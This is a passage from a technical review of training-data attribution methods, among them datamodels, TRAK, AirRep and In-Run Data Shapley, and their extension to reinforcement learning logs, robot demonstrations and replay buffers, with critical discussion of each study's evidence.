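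$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\left(\hat f(S_j)-f(S_j)\right)^2+\lambda\sum_i|w_i|$$

The penalty sets many weights to exactly zero, on the assumption that most training images don't matter to a given test image. Predictions were worse with 300,000 networks and no penalty than with 10,000 networks and the penalty.

For CIFAR-10, those 300,000 networks were each trained on a random half of the data. Training one took 17 seconds on one graphics processor, so a machine with eight could train about 40,000 a day. The same networks were used for all 10,000 test images.

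On new random halves of the training set, the predictions had a correlation above 0.99 with the average margin of 100 networks trained on each subset. This correlation is computed across many test images, so it is high partly because some images are easier than others regardless of the subset. But the predictions and average margins also had a strong linear relation within individual images.

A harder test removed between 10 and 1,280 training images chosen for their relevance to a test image. The predicted and measured effects had a correlation of 0.96. For a fifth of 300 test images, the weights could also be used to find fewer than 40 training images whose removal should cause a misclassification. The best of the other methods needed more than 600.

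### Why a linear formula can work

Ilyas and colleagues admit that they have little justification for assuming linearity and call its success an open question. The assumption probably works partly because random subsets of the same size are fairly alike. Suppose a prediction depends on how many of 1,000 similar training images are in the subset. A random half of the training set contains about 500 of them, and rarely fewer than 450 or more than 550. Over that range, the prediction can be almost linear in the number of images, even if it curves a lot between 0 and 1,000.

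A linear formula can also capture much of an interaction. Suppose including one of two copies raises the margin by 1 and including the second adds nothing. In random halves of the data, each copy matters only in the half of cases where the other is absent, so the best linear fit gives each a weight of 0.5. It predicts 0.25, 0.75 and 1.25 for subsets with no copies, one copy and both copies, while the true values are 0, 1 and 1. Each prediction is off by 0.25, but the fit still accounts for two thirds of the variation. The LDS, which Hu and colleagues criticise for assuming that effects add up, also uses random subsets, so additive scores benefit from the same averaging.

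*Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis* (Saunshi, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) develops a more general theory. It uses harmonic analysis to split the model's output into parts due to single training examples, pairs and larger groups. The paper uses this split to describe the fitted weights exactly, and to estimate the error of the best linear fit without computing the fit.

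The weights depend on the size of the subsets. If any one of several copies is enough to raise the margin by 1, a copy's weight is the chance that a subset contains none of the other copies. The table leaves out the penalty and is based on the assumption that each example enters a subset independently.

| Score | Each of two copies | Each of ten copies |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 |
| Datamodel, half of the data | 0.5 | 0.002 |
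| Datamodel, a tenth of the data | 0.9 | 0.39 |
| Data Shapley | 0.5 | 0.1 |

With ten copies, the weights from random halves add up to only 0.02, although removing all ten would lower the margin by 1. The weights from the smaller subsets add up to 3.9, far too much. Ilyas and colleagues saw a similar pattern in real images. For one test image, they found a group of near-duplicates with subsets of a tenth of the data, but not with random halves. Larger subsets seem better for predictions that depend on only a few training images.

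### TRAK

Park and colleagues designed TRAK to approach the accuracy of datamodels with far fewer networks. It starts by treating the network as linear near its trained parameters $\hat\theta$. If $p$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct class, the target is $f=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, and

$$f(z,\theta)\approx f(z,\hat\theta)+\nabla f(z,\hat\theta)^\top(\theta-\hat\theta)$$

The usual classification loss equals $\log(1+e^{-f})$, so training the linear version is a logistic regression with each example's gradient as its features.

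These lists have millions of entries, so TRAK shrinks them with a random projection, giving $\phi(z)=P^\top\nabla f(z,\hat\theta)$. It then applies a simplified version of a standard formula for leave-one-out effects in logistic regression:

$$\text{score}(z_i)=\phi(z_{\text{test}})^\top(\Phi^\top\Phi)^{-1}\phi(z_i)\,(1-p_i)$$

The rows of $\Phi$ are the projected gradients of the training examples. The factor $1-p_i$ makes the score small for examples that the network fits well. So far, the score is an influence function with a Gauss–Newton matrix.

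TRAK repeats the calculation for several networks, each trained on a different random subset. It averages $1-p_i$ and the rest of the formula separately across the networks, then multiplies the two averages. Averaging reduces the effect of random differences between networks, and training on subsets is meant to handle duplicates better. TRAK then moves every score towards zero by a fixed amount and sets the smallest ones to zero.

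With 100 networks, TRAK was about as good as datamodels built from 50,000 networks at finding training images whose removal changes a prediction. But the two methods often ranked individual images differently. Among training images with nonzero datamodel weights, the rank correlation between TRAK scores and those weights was only 0.26, though it was at most 0.03 for influence functions and TracIn. TRAK can also use several checkpoints from each training run, which reduces the number of runs needed. On CIFAR-10, 100 checkpoints from five runs gave an LDS of 0.329, compared with 0.355 for 100 separate runs.

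Park and colleagues also tested TRAK on a language model fine-tuned on short texts that state facts. Keyword search was much better than TRAK at finding the texts that state a given fact. But retraining the model without the texts TRAK selected lowered its accuracy on the facts by 34%, compared with 10% for the texts keyword search selected and 12% for the texts labelled as stating the facts. The model may have combined facts from several texts, or learned from similar wording. For example, a text that calls a person from Bulgaria "Bulgarian" could help it call a person from Korea "Korean".

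### Learning to score new texts

A datamodel has a separate weight for every pair of training and test examples, so it can't score new data. AirRep, by Sun and colleagues, instead trains a text encoder on the results of many training runs, and the encoder can then score texts that weren't used in any of those runs.

The runs used a language model with 0.5 billion parameters. For each pair of training subsets, the encoder learned to give a higher score to the subset that led to lower loss on other texts. Sun and colleagues ignored pairs with nearly equal results, whose order could easily be due to chance.

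Most of AirRep's improvement came from training the encoder, which had an average LDS of 0.08 beforehand. Training it with all the texts in a set weighted equally raised this to 0.20, and giving more weight to the strongest matches raised it to 0.26. Adding the same kind of weighting to existing methods helped only slightly. AirRep's lead over the best gradient-based method varied between collections. AirRep scored 0.46 to the other method's 0.27 on a collection of safe and unsafe replies, but the two scored almost the same on two of the other three collections.

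Once trained, AirRep is about 80 times as fast as that gradient-based method. A smaller version trained from scratch took less computation than LoGRA, including its training, once it had scored more than about 475,000 examples. The encoder also worked for models with up to 7 billion parameters, although Sun and colleagues tested it only on fine-tuning.

### Shapley values within one run

In-Run Data Shapley, by Wang and colleagues, needs no retraining. It treats each training step as a separate game in which the players are the examples in the batch. A subset's performance is how much the test loss would fall if the step used only that subset's gradients. An example's total value is the sum of its Shapley values over the steps that used it.

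If the fall in loss is treated as linear, the examples' contributions simply add up. Each example's Shapley value is then its own contribution, which is the same as TracIn's score for that step. A more accurate version includes the curvature of the test loss, $H_{\text{test}}$:

$$\text{value}(z)=\eta\, g_{\text{test}}^\top g_z-\frac{\eta^2}{2}\,g_z^\top H_{\text{test}}\sum_{z'\in\text{batch}}g_{z'}$$

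Here $g$ is an example's gradient and $\eta$ is the learning rate divided by the batch size. The second term lowers an example's value when the rest of the batch pushes the model in the same direction.

Suppose a model has one parameter $\theta=0$, the test loss is $\frac{1}{2}(\theta-1)^2$, and the batch contains two copies of an example with the same loss. With $\eta=0.5$, the step moves $\theta$ to 1, and the test loss falls from 0.5 to 0. The linear version gives each copy a score of 0.5, which adds up to twice the actual fall. The version with curvature gives each copy 0.25, so the scores add up to the actual fall of 0.5.

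Copies share credit in this way only if they are in the same batch. Otherwise, the earlier copy may get more credit, because the model has less left to learn by the time it reaches the later one. Like TracIn, the method also does not account for how later training steps erase or amplify an update.

Wang and colleagues add the test example to the batch and obtain all the products of gradients from one backward pass. The linear version therefore hardly slows training, and the version with curvature takes about twice as long. Users usually have to choose the test examples before training starts, although saved checkpoints allow an approximation afterwards.

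They applied the method to GPT-2 small, trained on about 10 billion tokens from the Pile. About 16% of the texts had negative values, and a new model trained without them reached the same test loss in about 25% fewer steps. The version that accounts for overlap within batches did about as well here as the one that doesn't. Influence functions did slightly worse.

The formulas assume plain gradient descent, but Wang and colleagues use them as an approximation for Adam. *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (2026) points out that the original method doesn't extend directly to Adam.

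### Explaining a procedure or one network

Retraining-based Shapley values and datamodels describe what a training procedure tends to produce. TRAK and AirRep also combine information from many networks. None of these scores is specific to one finished network. Hammoudeh and Lowd note that changing only the random seed can significantly change an example's influence, so these scores can differ greatly from the example's influence on a particular network. If an image raises a margin by 1 in half of all runs and lowers it by 1 in the other half, its average effect is zero, even though it changes the margin in every run.

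The average over training runs is useful for choosing data for future models, because nobody knows in advance how a particular run will turn out. It is less useful for investigating a mistake by a model already in use. Ilyas and Engstrom point out that even a method that predicts the average perfectly may fail to predict how a specific network behaves.

Among these methods, only In-Run Data Shapley gives values that depend on the batches and random choices of one actual run. It divides the fall in loss during that run among the training examples but, unlike MAGIC, doesn't predict how the same network would have turned out without a given example.

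## Tracing decisions to logged trajectories

If a reinforcement learning agent trains on a fixed log, such as hospital treatment records or recordings of people steering a robot arm, researchers can delete part of the log and retrain the agent, just as they can with a classifier's training photographs. But the examples in a log are less independent than photographs, because each transition starts in the state where the last one ended, so neighbouring transitions are correlated. Many agents also learn values, which are estimates of the return expected after an action. They compute an action's value partly from the values in the next state, so an error in one transition can spread to states many steps earlier.

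It is therefore not obvious whether one training example should be a transition, a whole trajectory or a cluster of trajectories. *TREX* (2026), which concerns agents with several objectives, gives the usual argument for trajectories, that an agent's decision typically results from a sequence of past experiences. *Behaviour Discovery and Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Rishav, Nath and colleagues, 2025) objects that a long trajectory may contain several distinct behaviours, so it divides trajectories into segments with one behaviour each and attributes actions to the segments.

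### One transition's effect on a value estimate

Off-policy evaluation can estimate how well a new treatment policy would work before a hospital tries it, using records of patients whom doctors treated in other ways. *Interpretable Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning by Highlighting Influential Transitions* (Gottesman, Futoma and colleagues, 2020) scores each transition in the records by its leave-one-out effect, which is how much the new policy's estimated value changes when that transition is removed. It flags a transition for an expert to check if the change exceeds a chosen share of the estimate, 5% in the experiments.

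They mostly use fitted Q-evaluation. Write $\hat q(x,a)$ for the estimated return from taking action $a$ in state $x$ and then following the new policy $\pi$. Each recorded transition, with reward $r_j$ and next state $x'_j$, supplies a target:

$$y_j=r_j+\gamma\,\hat q\big(x'_j,\pi(x'_j)\big)$$

In the tested version, the estimate for any state and action is the average of the targets for recorded transitions that took the same action in a similar state. The program repeats this averaging until rewards late in a trajectory affect the estimates at its start.

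Removing transition $j$ changes every average that includes it. If $m$ transitions contribute to an average $\hat q_i$, removing $j$ changes it by $(\hat q_i-y_j)/(m-1)$. For targets of 10, 2 and 0, the average is 4, and removing the 10 changes it by $(4-10)/2=-3$. The removal also changes the targets of transitions that lead to states like the one where $j$ started, and through them the estimates for earlier states. Gottesman and colleagues keep a matrix of how much each estimate depends on each reward, which lets them add up all these changes without rerunning the evaluation. Scoring every transition takes less computation than the evaluation.

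A transition has a large influence if few others resemble it and the new policy would pass through it on the way to an unusual return. In an artificial navigation task, Gottesman and colleagues deleted most of the transitions in two regions, only one of which led to rewards. The remaining transitions became influential only in that region.

Scores for individual transitions can also add up to more than the effect of removing them all together, which rarely happens with photographs. Suppose a single sequence of five transitions leads to a high reward, and nothing else in the log resembles it. Removing any one of the five cuts off the reward, so each has the same effect as removing all five, and their scores add up to five times the true effect. With identical copies of a training point, the sum was too small. Gottesman and colleagues show the expert only one transition from each such sequence.

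If an influential transition leads to a state where nobody in the records took the action the new policy would choose, the data cannot support the estimate, and no expert is needed to see this.

### What a doctor found in the records

Gottesman and colleagues applied this to data from 346 intensive-care patients with dangerously low blood pressure. The policy they evaluated gave each patient the most common treatment among the 50 most similar recorded cases. Six of the 6,863 transitions changed the estimate by more than 5%, and an intensive-care doctor helped interpret them.

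One of the six transitions, which showed a sharp, untreated drop in blood pressure, changed the estimate by 29%. The patient was alert and otherwise stable just before and after, so the doctor judged the reading to be a measurement error or a brief, harmless episode. In another, a patient suddenly deteriorated but the record showed treatment only at the next step, which the doctor attributed to a wrong time stamp. After the researchers replaced the reading in the first case and moved the treatments one step earlier in the second, neither transition was influential.

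Nobody knows the true value of this policy, so it is unclear whether the corrections made the estimate more accurate. A simulation of cancer treatment, where the true value is known, gives some support for the method. With plenty of data, the error was below 1% and the method flagged no transitions. With too little data, the error was 38%, and the method found an influential sequence that ended at a point where the records contained no data on the next step. In two noisier datasets, the influential transitions followed the typical course of the disease in the one with 8% error and departed from it in the one with 23% error. These are only four examples, and the researchers themselves judged how a clinician would interpret them.

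The scores also depend on the method used to estimate the value. Importance sampling, for instance, takes a weighted average of the returns of whole trajectories, so its scores are for trajectories rather than transitions. On the same cancer data, three versions of importance sampling each had a different set of five most influential trajectories.

All of these scores explain an estimate rather than an agent's decisions. The new policy is fixed before the evaluation starts, so deleting a patient from the evaluation records doesn't change what the policy would do.

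### Retraining without a cluster of trajectories

Deshmukh, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories*, explain an agent's own actions. They look for the smallest set of trajectories whose absence from training would have led to a different action. Trying every set would take far too many training runs, so they test a few clusters:

1. Pass each trajectory through a sequence model, a network that reads its states, actions and rewards in order, and average the model's outputs into one list of numbers.
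2. Group trajectories with similar lists into clusters. The clustering program chooses how many.
3. Summarise the whole log by adding up the lists and rescaling the result, then do the same for the log without each cluster.
4. Retrain the agent without each cluster, keeping the starting parameters and all other settings the same.
5. For the decision in question, find the retrained agents whose actions differ most from the original one. If several tie, pick the one whose data summary is closest to that of the full log, and attribute the decision to the cluster it did without.

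The experiments used 60 trajectories from a small grid with goals and lava, 717 from the submarine game Seaquest, and 1,000 from HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. The longer Seaquest and HalfCheetah trajectories were cut into pieces of 30 and 25 steps, respectively. Clustering produced 8 to 10 clusters per environment, many with a recognisable theme, such as refilling the submarine's oxygen.

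In one grid example, the agent moved right in one cell, and some of the trajectories the method picked out never came near that cell. This is plausible because values spread from state to state. A search for similar situations would have missed those trajectories.

Retraining without a whole cluster of trajectories measures the cluster's effect directly instead of adding up individual scores. It also handles near-copies better than leaving out one trajectory at a time, as long as the copies fall into the same cluster. If the agent can learn the same thing from two clusters, removing only one may still change nothing.

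The results for Seaquest raise a more serious doubt. The table lists the clusters by how much their removal changes the data summary.

| Cluster removed | Estimated value at the start | Actions that changed | Change in data summary | Decisions attributed to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.0 | | | |
| 5 | 87.3 | 93% | 0.20 | 31% |
| 7 | 89.2 | 92% | 0.31 | 26% |
| 0 | 50.9 | 92% | 0.48 | 11% |
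| 4 | 58.2 | 90% | 0.55 | 10% |
| 6 | 70.9 | 92% | 0.70 | 10% |
| 3 | 3.0 | 94% | 0.90 | 3% |
| 1 | 57.6 | 90% | 0.95 | 5% |
| 2 | 66.7 | 92% | 1.00 | 4% |

Seaquest has 18 possible actions, so two agents choosing at random would disagree about 94% of the time. Every retrained agent disagreed with the original almost that often. Nearly all the clusters therefore tie on most decisions, and the tie-break determines which one is credited. The attributions closely follow the change in the data summary, which doesn't depend on the agent. Removing cluster 3 cut the estimated value from 86 to 3, yet the method attributed only 3% of decisions to that cluster.

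On the grid too, removing the cluster of trajectories in which the agent falls into lava changed its action in 14% of states, as many as for any other cluster, but the method attributed no decisions to those trajectories.

Deshmukh and colleagues also trained a Seaquest agent with a different algorithm and got similar attributions, which they take as a sign of reliability. But the data summaries were the same for both agents, so the tie-break alone could explain the agreement. The published rates of changed actions are identical to four decimal places for the two algorithms, probably because of a mistake in one of the tables.

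The paper does not report two controls that would help. Retraining on the full log with a new random seed would show how often actions change by chance, and removing random sets of the same size as each cluster would show whether the cluster's contents matter. Removing two of the eight clusters in Seaquest and three of the ten in HalfCheetah produced agents with a higher estimated value than the original, although the paper states that the original matched or exceeded every retrained agent. Those clusters may have been harmful, or the differences may be noise.

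Ten people who knew the grid well also judged the explanations. When asked which trajectory best explained an action, they chose one of the method's picks 70% of the time. When asked to mark every relevant trajectory, nine chose one of the method's two picks, but they chose the other about as often as a random trajectory. Deshmukh and colleagues count the agreement in the method's favour and attribute the disagreement to people misunderstanding the agent, so neither result could have counted against the method.

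Attempts to reproduce the work had mixed results. In *'Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories'*, a reproducibility study, Abdel Sadek, Nulli and colleagues (2024) found only partial support for the original paper's main claims. In *Reproducibility Study of "Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories"*, Feng, Bot and colleagues (2024) judged the method effective but found that people had more trouble interpreting its explanations in complex environments.

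### Replaying a log without its mistakes

Retraining noise disappears if the agent is simple enough to replay its training exactly. Irfan, Khatim and Arief (2026), in *D'BEAST*, did this for an agent that drives a simulated car. It stores its values in a table with an entry for each action in each of a finite number of states, and each logged transition updates one entry:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\left[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\right]$$

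Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and the term with $\gamma$ drops out if the episode has ended. Replaying every update in order from the same starting table reproduces the trained agent exactly. Replaying the log without some experiences' updates gives the fixed-log effect of dropping them, with all later data kept as recorded.

Irfan and colleagues studied the agent's bad experiences, such as collisions, leaving the road or driving too fast near a pedestrian. One replay skipped the updates from these experiences, and another kept the updates but removed the penalties. The table covers three of the agent's six learning stages and gives the number of test drives, out of 40, that reached the goal in each.

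| Stage | Original | Bad experiences skipped | Only penalties removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop with four junctions | 40 | 27 | 9 |
| Pedestrian | 34 | 32 | 10 |
| Full task | 33 | 0 | 0 |

In the other three stages, the replays differed by at most two drives. In two of the stages shown, removing only the penalties hurt performance more than skipping the experiences. A dangerous action without its penalty can still earn a reward for moving forward, so the update may teach the agent to prefer that action. A penalised experience can therefore have a positive score, because the agent drives better after learning from it.

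Skipping an update can make a bad action look good. In a small test problem, an agent had to walk around a cliff. Skipping the updates from its falls left the value of stepping towards the cliff at its initial 0, compared with −109 in the original agent. This was higher than the values of the other actions, so the agent kept walking off the edge until time ran out. When the falls stayed in the log without their penalties, the agent still set off in the right direction.

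Irfan and colleagues then looked for the few bad experiences behind particular decisions. At one junction, the original agent preferred braking and steering left to driving straight on, by a margin of 6.14. In training episode 435, it had driven straight on from the same state and left the road. Skipping that update changed the margin to −1.49, so the agent would have driven straight on. Removing only the penalty left a margin of 0.48. The penalty therefore accounts for 5.66 of the total difference of 7.63, and the rest comes from the other reward and the end of the episode.

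All 47 decisions examined had such a group, and for 25 of them a single experience was enough. Removing random bad experiences from elsewhere in the log never changed the decision, but this test is easy to pass when each update changes only one entry of a table. In a harder test, removing ordinary experiences of the rejected action in the same state changed 6 of 26 decisions, so the bad experiences were not always the only cause.

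Many of the agent's choices on the full task were also close to ties, with a median gap of 0.009 between the two best actions, so one update could more easily change which action the agent chose. The results in the table include no comparison with removing equally many ordinary updates. In the full task, the replays changed 75,614 of 344,627 updates, so some of the damage may come from the number of changes.

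The driving agent had collected much of this log itself. If it had not left the road in episode 435, it might have tried driving straight on again later and learned the same lesson. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) shows that replaying a fixed log cannot, in general, determine how an agent that collects its own data would have developed.

### Choosing demonstrations for robots

In imitation learning, a robot's policy learns to predict what a person did in each recorded state. This is ordinary supervised learning, but a low prediction error doesn't guarantee that the robot will complete the task. *CUPID* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) therefore scores each demonstration by its influence on the expected return $J$, where an attempt $\tau$ has a return $R(\tau)$ of 1 if it succeeds and −1 if it fails.

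The difficulty is that $J$ depends on how the world responds to the robot, which nobody can differentiate. However, the policy's parameters don't affect how the world responds to a given action. They affect only the probability of choosing that action, so a standard result in reinforcement learning gives

$$\nabla J=\mathbb{E}_\tau\left[R(\tau)\sum_{(s,a)\in\tau}\nabla\log\pi(a\mid s)\right]$$

Putting this into the influence function gives each demonstration $\xi$ the score

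$$\text{score}(\xi)=\mathbb{E}_\tau\left[R(\tau)\sum_{(s,a)\in\tau}-\nabla\log\pi(a\mid s)^\top H^{-1}\nabla L(\xi)\right]$$

where $L(\xi)$ is the average prediction loss over the demonstration. A demonstration gains credit for making the actions in successful attempts more likely and loses credit for doing the same in failed ones. Agia and colleagues use TRAK to compute the terms in the sum, and average over 100 attempts in simulation or 25 on a real robot arm.

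In one real task, the robot had to pull a book off a shelf. The demonstrations showed two ways of doing this, and one usually appeared with a white background. The policy learned to rely on the background and succeeded in 44% of attempts. After the researchers filtered the demonstrations by score and retrained, it succeeded in 84%. With 25 attempts per policy, the exact figures are uncertain, but the difference is large.

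In another task, the robot had to tuck a bin under a shelf-like receptacle. Two thirds of the demonstrations slid the bin, and the rest picked it up first. The researchers then changed the bin's weight distribution so that sliding no longer worked, and every attempt failed. Selecting demonstrations by score raised the success rate to between 84% and 88%. This is hard to explain from the formula, because if a policy always fails, a tiny change to its parameters cannot change its return, so the exact score of every demonstration is zero. The useful ranking must have come from the small sample of attempts or from the approximations in the calculation.

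The scores sometimes differed from people's judgments of quality. On simulated tasks with quality labels, another method kept demonstrations with better labels, but policies trained on Agia and colleagues' selections did at least as well. The amount of data that can be discarded varies widely between tasks. About 15% of the demonstrations were enough for a simple lifting task, while removing almost any demonstration hurt performance on another task. Agia and colleagues also warn that picking the top-ranked demonstrations ignores interactions between them, a weakness that additive scores also have in other settings.

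*DataMIL* (Dass, Khaddaj and colleagues, 2025) selects from large collections of other robots' data to help with a new task. It uses either datamodels or derivatives through the whole training run, as in MAGIC. Its target function is the prediction loss on a few demonstrations of the new task, which avoids test runs on real robots. On one simulated task, selecting data with this loss gave only a slightly lower success rate than selecting it with measured success rates. Training on the selected tenth of the data gave seven times the success rate of training on all of it.

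The examples with the highest and lowest scores often looked alike and came from the same kind of robot. Examples with similar states can contain very different actions, and only some of those actions suit the new task. Selecting data by visual similarity would miss this difference.

Dass and colleagues also offer some evidence that the best unit to score depends on how much data there is, and not only on what counts as one behaviour. With a fixed amount of computation, a policy trains on each example fewer times when the dataset is larger, so the scores of single examples become noisier. Scoring pieces of trajectories was a good compromise between noise and detail for a collection of 4,500 demonstrations, but whole trajectories gave more reliable scores for a much larger collection from many laboratories. Scoring still takes several times as much computation as training a policy on all the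 data.

Some agents learn from a world model, a network that predicts how the environment will respond and replaces it during training. *Action Shapley* (Ghosh and Dutta, 2026) uses a version of the Shapley value to choose the world model's training data. In five case studies with scarce data, its selections consistently did better than ad hoc ones. Its algorithm also needed over 80% less computation than the conventional exact calculation. The computation needed for the exact calculation doubles with each added data point, so an 80% reduction allows only two or three more points.

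## Scoring stored experiences in a replay buffer

Irfan and colleagues could exactly replay a driving log because each logged transition changed one table entry once. Most agents with neural networks use each transition many times, and each use changes parameters that also affect the agent's behaviour in other states.

These agents keep old transitions in a replay buffer. Every few steps, the agent draws a random batch from the buffer and updates its networks on it. Neighbouring transitions resemble one another, so a random batch gives a more balanced update than the latest few steps would. The agent can also learn from a rare event more than once. *Prioritized Experience Replay* (Schaul, Quan and colleagues, 2015) describes the standard settings for DQN (deep Q-network), an agent that plays Atari video games. DQN's buffer holds the last million transitions, and the agent updates on 32 of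 them after every four new ones, so it uses each transition eight times on average.

Some agents reuse experience far more. In *Which Experiences Are Influential for RL Agents?*, Hiraoka, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained simulated walking robots with four updates per new transition and 256 transitions per batch, so each transition was used about 1,000 times on average. The buffer was large enough to keep every transition, so early ones had more chances to be drawn. A transition collected at step $i$ of $T$ should be used roughly $1{,}024\ln(T/i)$ times, which is about 4,700 for one collected 1% of the way through the run and about 110 for one collected 90% of the way through.

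Measuring every leave-one-out effect for a run of a million steps would take a trillion steps of training.

### Why surprise is not influence

Many agents already rank their stored transitions, but for a different purpose. Prioritised experience replay, the method that Schaul and colleagues introduced, draws a transition more often if the agent predicted its outcome badly. The prediction error, $\delta = r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)$, is the same quantity as in the driving agent's updates, except that a network now computes $Q$. The chance of drawing transition $i$ is

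$$P(i)=\frac{p_i^{\alpha}}{\sum_k p_k^{\alpha}},\qquad p_i=|\delta_i|+\epsilon$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ gives every transition some chance of being drawn. "Prioritized Experience Replay" uses $\alpha=0.6$, so a transition with ten times the error of another is drawn about four times as often. To limit the resulting bias, the agent takes smaller steps on transitions it draws often, and this correction gets stronger during training. Across 49 Atari games, prioritising raised DQN's median score from 48% to 106% of the human level.

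A priority has no target function, so it is not a training-point score. It is never negative, so it can't identify harmful experiences. It also shrinks as the agent learns, so a transition the agent learned a lot from may end up with a priority near zero. Schaul and colleagues suggest that the total number of times the agent replays a transition roughly indicates its usefulness, but this count has no target function either.

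Large errors can also come from chance alone. *Correcting Within-Group Self-Selection Bias in Prioritized Replay* (Miró López-Feliu and van Hoof, 2026) gives an example with two actions. The safe action always gives a reward of 2. The risky one gives 100 with a probability of 1% and otherwise nothing, so it is worth 1 on average. If the agent has correctly estimated this value as 1, a win has an error of 99 and a loss has an error of 1. With $\alpha=0.6$, wins make up about 14% of the risky transitions the agent replays instead of 1%, so the risky action's average reward appears to be almost 14. The partial correction used early in training reduces this to about 5, which still makes the risky action look better than the safe one.

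In the experiment, agents with prioritised replay eventually learned to choose the safe action, but they took longer than agents that drew transitions uniformly. Their average test reward over all of training was 1.59, compared with 1.97 for the uniform agents. Miró López-Feliu and van Hoof then used the priorities only to choose a state and action, and drew uniformly from the outcomes recorded for that pair. This raised the average to 1.97.

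Carrasco-Davis, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay*, instead change the priority itself. They estimate how much of the error the agent could still remove by learning, $E$, and how much is noise, $A$, and use

$$p_i=\tfrac{1}{2}\log\left(1+\frac{E}{A}\right)$$

This gave a higher median score on 57 Atari games than prioritising by raw error, even when the agents were otherwise identical.

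Noise is probably not the whole problem, though. In *Investigating the Interplay of Prioritized Replay and Generalization*, Panahi, Patterson and colleagues (2024) tested several forms of prioritised replay, including one that averages out the noise in the errors. Prioritising helped when the agent only had to predict returns and stored its values in a table. When the agent had to choose actions, none of the variants consistently beat uniform replay. Learning from an experience with a large error may not improve the agent's behaviour, even when the error isn't just noise.

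### Turn-over dropout

Hiraoka and colleagues estimate influence with a technique from supervised learning. Ordinary dropout switches off a random part of a network at each training step, which reduces overfitting. Kobayashi, Yokoi and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Estimation of Influence of a Training Instance*, give each training example its own fixed pattern, or mask, which switches off about half of the network whenever the network trains on that example. The example therefore never directly updates the other half. They call this turn-over dropout, because reversing the mask gives a network that has not trained on the example. The score compares the two halves:

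$$\text{score}(z)=L\big(z_{\text{test}},\text{half without }z\big)-L\big(z_{\text{test}},\text{half with }z\big)$$

One training run is enough to score every example, and each score needs only two passes through the network. The program can regenerate the masks from a random seed instead of storing them. Scoring 10,000 training texts for one test text took 35 seconds with BERT, compared with 10 minutes for Koh and Liang's method.

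In one check, the half that had trained on an example fitted it increasingly well as training went on. The other half's loss on that example stayed close to the loss on unseen test examples, as expected if the mask keeps the example out of that half's training.

Training with only half of the network can lower accuracy. For a BERT sentiment classifier, accuracy fell from 90.0% to 88.3% with 5,000 training examples, but only from 90.5% to 90.2% with 20,000. An image network's accuracy fell from 92.0% to 86.2%, and adding ordinary dropout brought it back to 91.3%. Kobayashi and colleagues left the image network's early layers unmasked because masking every layer made training unstable. Those layers learned from every image, so each image still influenced both halves of the network.

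### Masks for an agent's experiences

*Which Experiences Are Influential for Your Agent?* (2023) first combined turn-over dropout with experience replay, and Hiraoka and colleagues developed the method further in 2024. Their agent has a policy network that chooses actions and value networks that estimate returns. Each of these combines the outputs of 20 small networks, and a mask switches whole small networks on or off. In early tests, a single experience had a negligible effect on performance, so they gave one mask to each group of 5,000 consecutive experiences.

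1. The agent acts with all of its small networks switched on, and stores each transition with its group number.
2. The agent draws a batch from the buffer. For each transition, it computes the estimated value, the value it should have predicted and the policy's action using only the small networks that the group's mask leaves on. It then updates only those networks.
3. To score a group, the researchers reverse its mask and measure the performance of the remaining small networks.

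If the target is the expected return $J$, the score of group $g$ is

$$\text{score}(g)=J(\text{full policy})-J(\text{policy with the mask of }g\text{ reversed})$$

Hiraoka and colleagues tested whether the masks isolate experiences on four simulated robots: Hopper, Walker2d, Ant, and Humanoid. For each stored experience, they checked whether the value network predicted it better with the mask than with the mask reversed. It did for more than 90% of experiences on every robot. They also checked whether the half of the policy that had trained on the experience chose an action with a higher estimated value than the other half did. It did for more than 70% of experiences on Hopper, 80% on Walker2d and Ant, and 90% on Humanoid, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

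These checks show that a group's own half learned more from it than the other half did, but not that the other half behaves like an agent retrained without the group, because Hiraoka and colleagues didn't retrain any agents for comparison. They estimated that retraining would take more than 460 days for Humanoid, while their method took about 39 hours. Their method is faster by a factor of roughly 300, which is also the number of groups, because retraining needs one run per group and the masks need only one run in total.

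### Which experiences mattered

As training went on, the value networks' fit to a stored experience depended more on having trained on that experience if it was old than if it was recent. Hiraoka and colleagues see this as a sign that the networks overfit to early experience, a known problem in reinforcement learning. Repeated training could explain part of the pattern, because the agent had trained on the oldest transitions thousands of times. The policy showed no clear pattern of this kind.

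Older experiences also tended to make the value estimates less accurate, especially for Humanoid. Some of the groups that lowered the return contained stumbles or falls. Bad experiences can still be useful for training, since the driving agent couldn't complete its full task without learning from its own.

In another test, Hiraoka and colleagues planted 5,000 corrupted experiences halfway through training in eight other simulated tasks. They multiplied each reward by −100, so that good actions looked very bad. In seven of the eight tasks, these experiences strongly influenced how well the value networks fitted them. But when scored by their influence on the accuracy of the value estimates, the corrupted experiences got strongly positive scores, as if they had helped, while some ordinary experiences got negative ones. Hiraoka and colleagues suggest that the corrupted data may have kept the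 agent from learning properly from the rest. If so, deleting the experiences with the worst scores would have removed the wrong ones.

### Switching off harmful experience

A reversed mask can also improve an agent without retraining. Hiraoka and colleagues trained ten agents per robot and, in each of the two with the lowest returns, switched off the group with the most harmful score. The average return rose from about 1,000 to more than 3,000 for Hopper, and also improved substantially for Walker2d. They did the same for the two agents with the least accurate value estimates. For Humanoid, the average relative error late in training fell from about 30 to about 20, which is still very large.

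The gains in return are real, but they are weak evidence that the deleted experiences caused the poor performance. Training on Hopper ran for 125 groups, so by the end the researchers were choosing the best of about 125 random halves of the policy. Some of those halves might get a higher return than the whole policy for reasons unrelated to any group. Trying the same number of random halves that don't correspond to a group would test this.

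Scoring the return is also much slower than scoring how well the networks fit their own data, because the researchers have to run every half in the simulator. This took up to 3 million extra steps, twice as many as in the longest training runs. That many steps may be acceptable in a simulator but not on a physical robot.

### What the masks change and what they miss

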